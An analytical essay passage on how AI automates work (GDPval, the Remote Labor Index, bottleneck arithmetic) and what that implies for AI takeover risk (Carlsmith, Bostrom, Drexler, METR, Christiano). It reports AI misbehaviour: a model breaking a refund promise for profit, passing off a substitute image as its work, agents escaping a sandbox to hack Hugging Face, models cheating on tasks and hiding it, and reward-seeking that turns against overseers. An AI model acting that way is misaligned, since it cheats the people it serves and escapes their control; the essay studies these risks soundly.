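In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed treating a job as a bundle of tasks and asking which of them a computer can do. They called a task routine if a programmer could write rules for it, as with a bank teller's record-keeping or repetitive factory assembly. Their examples of non-routine tasks included diagnosing an illness, legal writing, managing people and driving a lorry. They predicted that cheaper computers would replace people at routine tasks and make them more productive at non-routine problem solving and communication. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this prediction fairly well, since routine work shrank fastest in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

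The model assumes that people have to write the rules, so it applies less well to machines that pick up tacit knowledge from examples. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, took machine learning into account and named three remaining barriers to automation: perception and manipulation (such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence and social intelligence. With a group of machine learning researchers, they decided whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical program to predict those decisions from nine features of the jobs, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations.

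"The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70 percent. Well-paid, highly educated workers mostly faced a low probability. The estimate was 79 percent for drivers of heavy lorries and 3.8 percent for writers and authors. All these figures derive from opinions about 70 jobs, so they are less precise than they look.

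Ten years later Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about language models. They counted a task as exposed if a model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality of the result. They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 percent at least half. Better-paid work tended to be more exposed. Jobs that depend on writing and programming were the most exposed, while jobs that depend on science and critical thinking were less exposed, which gives the separation thesis a little support.

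Of Frey and Osborne's barriers to automation, perception and manipulation has held up best. Eloundou's team found no exposed tasks in dishwashing. Exposure in their study is also weaker evidence of automation than people often assume, because a task can count as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, and somebody still has to do the rest.

AI mostly improves gradually and at many tasks at once, according to *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks. It found little sign of AI mastering one narrow group of tasks at a time and stopping at the rest, as one might expect if a barrier kept AI from doing some tasks. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so a barrier could still exist for other tasks.

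### What has happened to jobs so far

People have used language models for roughly the kinds of work that Eloundou's team expected. In February 2025 Anthropic researchers matched about four million conversations with Claude to lists of occupational tasks. Programming and writing made up nearly half of the conversations. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 percent of occupations, but for at least three quarters of the tasks in only about 4 percent.

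The evidence on employment is less clear. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the most exposed occupations had done much better. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours among 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations up to the end of 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Both studies measured the effects of models much weaker than those of 2026.

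Freelance work should react sooner, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the job. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) collected figures for Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms. Postings for writing jobs fell by 32 percent in 2025, and those for translation jobs fell by 20 percent. In the first half of 2026, entry-level jobs fell by 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole site. Upwork's managers said AI was particularly hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

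This is roughly what the separation thesis predicts, since a small job for a beginner usually comes with clear instructions. But it isn't strong evidence, because the whole site was shrinking, perhaps partly for other reasons, and beginners differ from experts in many ways besides judgement. The fall in writing jobs also fits badly with Frey and Osborne's view of creative work as a barrier.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

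Suppose a consultant spends ten hours on a report, nine of them on research and writing and one talking to the client. An AI system makes the nine hours go ten times faster. The report now takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 hours, so she works about 5.3 times as fast, not ten. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The conversation with the client is a bottleneck task, one that limits how much automating everything else can achieve. Even if the research and writing took no time, she could never work more than ten times as fast.

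| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Automating tasks can therefore look impressive while output hardly changes. If AI doubles the speed of a third of someone's work, the whole job gets done only 1.2 times as fast. The Danish workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time.

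The table also shows why the last tasks matter most. If automated work takes no time, automating the first 90 percent brings a tenfold gain, and automating the next 9 percent brings another. The formula is the same whether the last tenth involves deciding what the client really needs or providing a signature that the law requires from a person. A defender of the separation thesis could say that the last tenth contains the higher-order capacities, so AI has hardly begun on what counts, but the formula can't establish this.

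A common objection is that firms also change the tasks that remain. If the consultant's firm has clients fill in a form before they meet her, and the conversation shrinks to half an hour, the report takes 1.4 hours and the speed-up rises from 5.3 to 7.1. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David described a similar pattern in the adoption of electricity. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

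OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, gives some evidence that this is happening again. Clients were combining tasks in new ways, and AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but people plausibly do reorganise work around a tool that makes parts of it easier.

The objection is a good reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent, but it isn't evidence that machines are acquiring judgement. A firm that replaces a conversation with a form has reduced the amount of judgement the work requires. Productivity could therefore rise a great deal without machines making any progress in the higher-order capacities. It could also stay flat while machines acquired those capacities, if people were slow to change how they worked.

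### GDPval

Researchers can test AI systems on samples of real work without waiting for the economy to adjust. OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. The tasks come with detailed instructions and any files the worker needs, and take a professional about seven hours on average.

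Other professionals in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a person's without being told which is which. They could sometimes guess, because Grok's output occasionally included its name. In the first results, from autumn 2025, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human work 47.6 percent of the time.

Many of the models' failures had little to do with higher-order capacities. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Instructions to check its work thoroughly eliminated the squares and raised its success rate by five percentage points. About 3 percent of its failures were catastrophic, meaning the work would have done real harm, for example by recommending fraud.

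GDPval also gives a good example of a bottleneck. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But a professional needed 109 minutes to check the result, and 61 percent of the time it wasn't good enough. If she then did the task herself, the average time was

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times as fast as doing without the model. Letting the model try again until it succeeded raised this to 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time, a single try would have made the work slower. Even an instant and perfect model would make the work only 3.7 times as fast if somebody spent 109 minutes checking everything it did. These figures are a little unfair to the models, because people's work needs checking too and reviewers get quicker with practice.

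### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, leaves more to the worker. It contains 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, music, product designs and video games. People had already done nearly all of them for pay. The projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5, and the typical price was $200.

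The AI system gets the brief and files that a client gave a freelancer. In one project, the brief asks for a one-minute cartoon advertisement that builds trust in a tree-care company's brand. The only file is a recorded voiceover, so the system has to decide what to show. Three human judges compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, produced acceptable work in 2.5 percent of the projects.

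Scores on both tests have risen quickly since then.

| Date | Best GDPval score | Best Remote Labor Index score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | 74% | 4.2% |
| May 2026 | about 85% | – |
| July 2026 | – | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | – | 41.3% |

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the February scores, and Every's *After Automation* (2026) gives the May score. OpenAI has since made a harder version of GDPval, with longer assignments, for its own use. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

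Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on the Remote Labor Index in November, doing at least as well as the freelancer on 41.3 percent of the projects and falling short on the other 58.7 percent. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) puts the next best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at 21.3 and 20.8 percent. The test leaves out conversations with clients, teamwork and work whose results take months to appear, so the score doesn't measure the share of all remote work that AI can do.

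### Explaining the gap between the tests

In February 2026 the best scores on the two tests were 70 percentage points apart. Differences between the tests other than the planning and judgement they require probably explain most of this gap, so it does not by itself show that models could do specified tasks but lacked the abilities that whole projects need.

GDPval tasks mostly call for text and office documents. The Remote Labor Index includes more video, sound and three-dimensional models, partly because its designers chose work that judges could inspect in a web browser. AI models were much weaker at producing these, and their tools were poor. Brand and Burnham note that one setup used a Linux desktop, which can't run standard professional software such as Photoshop. At first, the AI models also had only an hour for each project.

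Of the work that Mazeika and colleagues examined, 17.6 percent had corrupted files and 35.7 percent was incomplete. One system delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. This was probably a limit of the tool, since video generators at the time made clips of about eight seconds, but a worker with any judgement would have noticed that most of the video was missing.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July the testers had provided more than 30 professional programs and allowed up to 24 hours for each project. They had also raised the budget per project from $30, the figure in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, to $50, or $150 for the expensive Fable 5. The models had improved too, so the rise from 4.2 to 15.8 percent doesn't show how much the tools mattered. Better tools can't fully explain the rise, because GPT-5.5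 scored only 6.3 percent with similar ones.

Missing information can't explain the gap either, since both tests supply everything the worker needs to know.

If planning were the main obstacle, models should do worse on longer projects, which is the assumption behind METR's time horizons. They did on GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. This is some evidence that planning isn't the main obstacle, but a project's length in hours may be a bad measure of how much planning it needs. For example, a freelancer spent 60 hours on a model of some earbuds and five short animations, much of it probably on fiddly details. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the hardest projects in November were still those with many files that have to be consistent with each other, such as a model of a house that must look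 right from every side. Simon's architect had the same difficulty keeping separate decisions consistent.

Poor judgement seems to have played some part. Agents overrated their own work, and results improved when a second agent criticised it as a demanding client would. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a different bathroom. A judge has to open the model and look at it to catch this. An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the automated judge's difficulty using professional software. If they are right, some of what looks like bad judgement is really difficulty seeing and handling the work.

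A cleaner way to test for planning and judgement is to keep the task the same and remove some of the guidance. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42 percent of their length on average, leaving out where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. GPT-5, a model from 2025, did worse, mostly because it had trouble working out the context. Newer models seem to have a similar problem. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Planning and judgement may therefore do more to explain how either test differs from a job than how the two tests differ from each other.

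### New tasks for people

Even when a machine seems to do a whole task, people often end up with new work. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, calls this displacement rather than replacement. When factories introduced machines, somebody had to oil and repair them. When a restaurant uses an app instead of waiters, the customers enter their own orders, unpaid. With AI, the new tasks typically include setting goals, monitoring the system and preparing its training material. A client who uses a chatbot instead of hiring a translator on Upwork has to explain the job and decide whether the translation is good.

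Setting goals and evaluating results are higher-order by the criteria used earlier, so this partly supports the separation thesis. Every, a media and software company of nearly 30 people, says it has automated everything it can and has more work than before. In one week an AI agent closed 81 of 202 customer support conversations without help, which left the support manager more time for the difficult ones and for improving the agent. The company sells AI products and advice, which is a reason to treat its optimism about human work with some caution.

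The work people still do is an unreliable guide to what machines can't do, because much of the new work that automation creates takes little judgement. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American workers, 40 percent said that in the previous month they had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Typing your own order into a restaurant's app doesn't take much judgement either.

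Displacement has lasted because earlier machines couldn't do the new tasks that people moved on to. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the work they learned next. An AI system that could do all of today's remote work, without special preparation for each kind, could probably learn tomorrow's as well. The Remote Labor Index already provides a small example. Automation creates new tasks for people, such as checking an agent's work for mistakes, and by July 2026 a second agent was doing some of that checking. Human judges still had to make the final decision, because the automated judge accepted two to three times as many of the newest models' projects as the human judges did.

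## Which capacities matter for AI risk

If automating tasks doesn't bring strong AI closer, it may seem not to bring dangerous AI closer either. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He saw no realistic path from the useful software his field was building to machines that turn evil. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected*, Yann LeCun similarly thinks language models are unlikely ever to reach human-level intelligence, compares their intelligence to a cat's, and often disputes claims that AI threatens human existence.

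Anyone who concludes from the separation thesis that automating tasks brings us no closer to a machine that could take control must also assume that only strong AI could permanently take control away from people. Somebody can accept the thesis and reject this assumption. A machine can also be dangerous in other ways without being strong AI. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described how they took a program that steered drug design away from poisonous molecules and made it look for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The program couldn't plan, but a murderer could have supplied the planning. The harder question is whether machines that fall short of strong AI could take control by themselves.

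### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith thinks a certain kind of AI system might seek and gain power over people, and he lists three properties it would need.

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power in today's world. *Examples are scientific research, hacking, military strategy and persuasion.*
- **Agentic planning:** it makes plans to achieve its objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out. *MuZero does this when it plays chess. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't, unless it is using the plan to pursue an objective of its own.*
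- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world shows fairly accurately what would happen if it gained or lost power. *It could say what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and use the answer in its plans. AlphaGo couldn't, because its model covers only the Go board.*

The combination is dangerous because power helps with almost any objective. A system trying to cure a disease, win a war or raise a company's share price will usually do better with more money and computers, and will do worse if somebody switches it off. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

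He says such a system needn't be AGI. It has to beat people at only some tasks, so one that excelled at hacking and strategy but couldn't write a decent poem might qualify. It could also consist of many smaller systems working together.

Of the four higher-order capacities, the conditions clearly require planning, and enough reasoning to predict what people will do. They require creativity only where the tasks do. A program can break into a computer by exploring possibilities that the computer's designers overlooked, without changing any rules. The conditions also require judgement in making good estimates, but not in valuing the right things. A machine with poor values may be more dangerous than one with good values. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending machine business, it promised a customer a refund but didn't pay it, because keeping the money raised its balance. Knowing what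 not to do for profit is a higher-order capacity, and lacking it made the machine less safe.

Carlsmith also turned his argument into a calculation. In 2021 he gave each of six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build systems with all three properties, at a price they can afford | 65% |
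| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This will end with nearly everyone permanently losing power | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5 percent. A year later he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He emphasises that these are guesses, but they help show how much depends on the separation thesis, which bears mainly on the first premise. Somebody who found the thesis convincing and halved the probability of that premise would also halve the total, to about 2.5 percent, which is still a lot for a catastrophe of this size. Somebody who thinks that events since 2021 have settled the first two premises would get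 about 10 percent from the other four.

The second premise is more obvious now than it was in 2021, because by 2026 AI companies were competing to sell agents that plan. Carlsmith pointed out that many valuable tasks, such as translating text and classifying proteins, don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, so companies might have automated most work without building systems capable of either. But he thought that planning would be useful, and that it might appear as a by-product of training a sophisticated system.

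### Bostrom's six capabilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed powerful abilities in more detail in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book is mostly about machines that greatly exceed people in virtually every field, but Bostrom noted that some abilities would matter much more than others in a struggle for control. The table lists his six abilities and adds how quickly a machine could find out whether it had succeeded at each.

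| Capability | What it could bring | How quickly success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | A better version of the machine | Often quickly: testers can score a new model |
| Strategy | Distant goals, even against clever opponents | Slowly: a plan may take years to work |
| Social manipulation | Help from people, including its guards | Partly: one person answers at once, a country doesn't |
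| Hacking | Computers, money and control of equipment | At once: the machine gets in or it doesn't |
| Technology research | New weapons and tools | Partly: simulations are fast, laboratories are slow |
| Economic productivity | Money to pay for everything else | Partly: a sale is quick, a reputation isn't |

A machine could have all the capacities that matter for AI risk and still lack much of what people value in human intelligence, such as the ability to appreciate music, bring up a child or know what makes a life go well.

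If machines learn some skills early mostly because success at them is easy to check, they should become good at hacking and AI research before they become good at strategy. The evidence so far fits this prediction. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models have done much worse at strategy. In February, the best model in the vending machine simulation made about an eighth of what a good strategy could have earned.

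This order is not very reassuring, because Bostrom thought that a machine good enough at improving intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five. Whether people can rely on machines' poor strategy to keep them safe therefore depends largely on how much of AI research machines can take over.

### Automating AI research piece by piece

Writers used to imagine this as a single machine rewriting its own program. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, argued that no such machine was necessary. His argument runs roughly as follows:

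1. AI research consists of tasks, such as collecting data, designing networks, running experiments and comparing the results.
2. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, with a separate system for each.
3. Each new system makes research faster, including research on the next system.
4. Eventually the whole process could be automatic, and could produce a system for almost any task that somebody asks for.
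5. At no stage does any single system need to be general or have goals of its own.

In Drexler's view, the insurance company with a thousand separate programs would also have programs that write new ones, so it would look about as flexible to outsiders as its rival with one general learner.

RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) explains why AI research suits this approach. Progress comes mostly from experiments rather than theory, so companies have to build many prototypes, and much of that work is easy to specify and measure. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes researchers adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and looking for ways to get more out of the same computers. It also reports an estimate by Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, that perhaps only a few dozen people are responsible for the biggest innovations. Companies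 could run thousands or millions of copies of a system that matched those people.

Small gains add up when each one speeds up the next. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation cuts the development time of the next by a fifth. The next three would take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, so four generations would arrive in about 35 months instead of 48. The gains would shrink if research came to depend on something better software couldn't speed up, such as waiting for large experiments to finish running.

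If Drexler is right, the causal reading of the separation thesis is false. A program that tunes the settings of a neural network has no judgement or creativity, but it helps researchers build systems that might. The constitutive reading still holds, because the tuning program is not part of a strong AI, just as a crane is not part of the building it helps to put up. But the program's lack of judgement and creativity doesn't show that strong AI is far off.

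A defender of the causal reading could reply in two ways. The first is that AI research includes deciding which experiments are worth running, so nobody could automate all of it without automating research taste. This may be true, but research can become much faster long before it is fully automated, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking. The second reply is Deutsch's view that strong AI requires a new philosophical idea. If so, faster experiments might only bring current methods to their limit sooner. Drexler's argument therefore works best against people who think the present kind of research could eventually lead to strong AI and are relying on it being slow.

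Drexler thought his picture was fairly hopeful, because power is of little use to a system that does one limited task and then stops, and because people would still choose what to build. Carlsmith agrees that an automated economy might rely mostly on such systems, but he warns that a group of systems can engage in agentic planning even if none of its members does.

### How much of AI research machines do

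The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for 11 weeks. METR published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its best guess was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

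METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but considered this number very uncertain.

People were still in charge of the research and mostly used AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training a model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

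Machines do much more of the routine work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's software, and that engineers were adding eight times as much code as before. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that eight times the code almost certainly doesn't mean eight times the work, and describes the engineers as directing and reviewing instead of typing. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the coding tasks with the vaguest instructions, up from 26 percent six months earlier. This is some evidence of progress on a higher-order criterion, since a vague instruction leaves the machine to set more of the goal.

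Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, up from almost none at the beginning of the year. By the formula for bottlenecks, doing a quarter of the work instantly would make the whole only a third faster. If AI is behind most of a doubling in speed, it must also be making people much faster at the other three quarters. One researcher told METR about promising directions that his colleagues had found because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". People still think of ideas and choose among the results, but being able to test more ideas partly makes up for not knowing which are worth trying.

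There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and performance on these may have improved faster than on messier work. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one unusually large training run produced a single jump in the scores, and that the underlying rate has risen by a factor of only about 1.4. METR replies that its other evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously, but Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the public version. Staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this very weak evidence.

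Even Ord's figure would be a problem for the causal reading if much of the increase comes from AI. It would also exceed what some specialists expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### What the Riemann proof means for risk

Two weeks after METR's report, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis raised the question of how far machines' mathematical ability extends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for it. His reason, which thezvi quotes, is that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

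Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Weapons need about 90 percent, so it would not be an immediate threat. But most of the work of enrichment is in the early stages, and a factory that can reach 15 percent can usually go further. The comparison holds only if AI is similar, which is disputed.

An ability can be a poor sign of dangerous AI even if people named it in advance. Understanding AI cites a story in Bostrom's book in which an AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into a giant computer to work on it. The story illustrates how a harmless goal could lead to disaster. It gives no reason to think that only a dangerous machine could find a proof, and Claude found one with Alpöge's help.

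Understanding AI also describes the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes a related distinction between deductive fields and those that depend on experiments. AI has quickly produced major results in theoretical computer science, which is deductive, but physicists still have to wait for laboratory experiments to learn which of two good theories is true.

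Wedding planning is a fair test of strong AI, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on mathematical ability carrying over to AI research rather than to wedding planning. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, thinks it will. In Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he says that AI research is less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, and that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

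Those obstacles could be large. Checking a proof by computer takes little time or computing power, whereas testing an idea about training may take weeks on thousands of expensive chips. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in November that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). But he added that machine learning also attracts far more money and attention, and he thought it could see similar gains.

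Results in AI research seem to be harder to score than mathematical proofs but easier to score than wedding plans. The scores are slow and expensive to get, and sometimes misleading. The proof is therefore some evidence that machines will speed up AI research, but METR's findings are better evidence because they come from AI research itself.

### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, in the first of three lectures in Toronto, Christiano warned of a high risk that AI would take over within three years. He helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military.

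Christiano had no model for calculating the risk. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he compares it to a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes it will be much lower, but thinks it remains "exceptionally high" with realistic government policies. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Fifteen percent is already high for a catastrophe, so he may have changed his mind less than the headlines suggested.

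Christiano's reason is partly speed. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a reasonable chance of AI systems "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year, as thezvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He expects automated research to produce strong AI soon, so he is not relying on Carlsmith's point that something less than strong AI could be enough.

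The other part is about what training teaches models to want:

1. Training rewards a model for high scores, so it may come to want high scores rather than what its developers intended.
2. Cheating sometimes gets a higher score than honest work.
3. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to hide it better.
4. A model that wants high scores badly enough may come to see the people who restrict it as obstacles, and may try to remove their control.

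Good evidence supports the first three steps. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks, and small models trained with rubrics learned to please the marker instead of improving their answers. The Hugging Face break-in shows how far such behaviour can go. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them divided the work of the attack.

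Step 4 is the least certain. Christiano himself says the agents at Hugging Face did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. A model whose only goal is a high score might also stop once it has changed the score. But it might try to prevent anyone from changing it back, and for that it would need power over the people who could. The model could do this without caring about anything in Smith's sense or having a mind in Searle's sense.

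Deutsch draws the opposite conclusion about control. He thinks a truly creative machine would be a person, and that controlling it with rewards and punishments would be immoral and would ruin its thinking. He argues that people should instead give it full rights and a place in their culture, and persuade it as they would anyone else.
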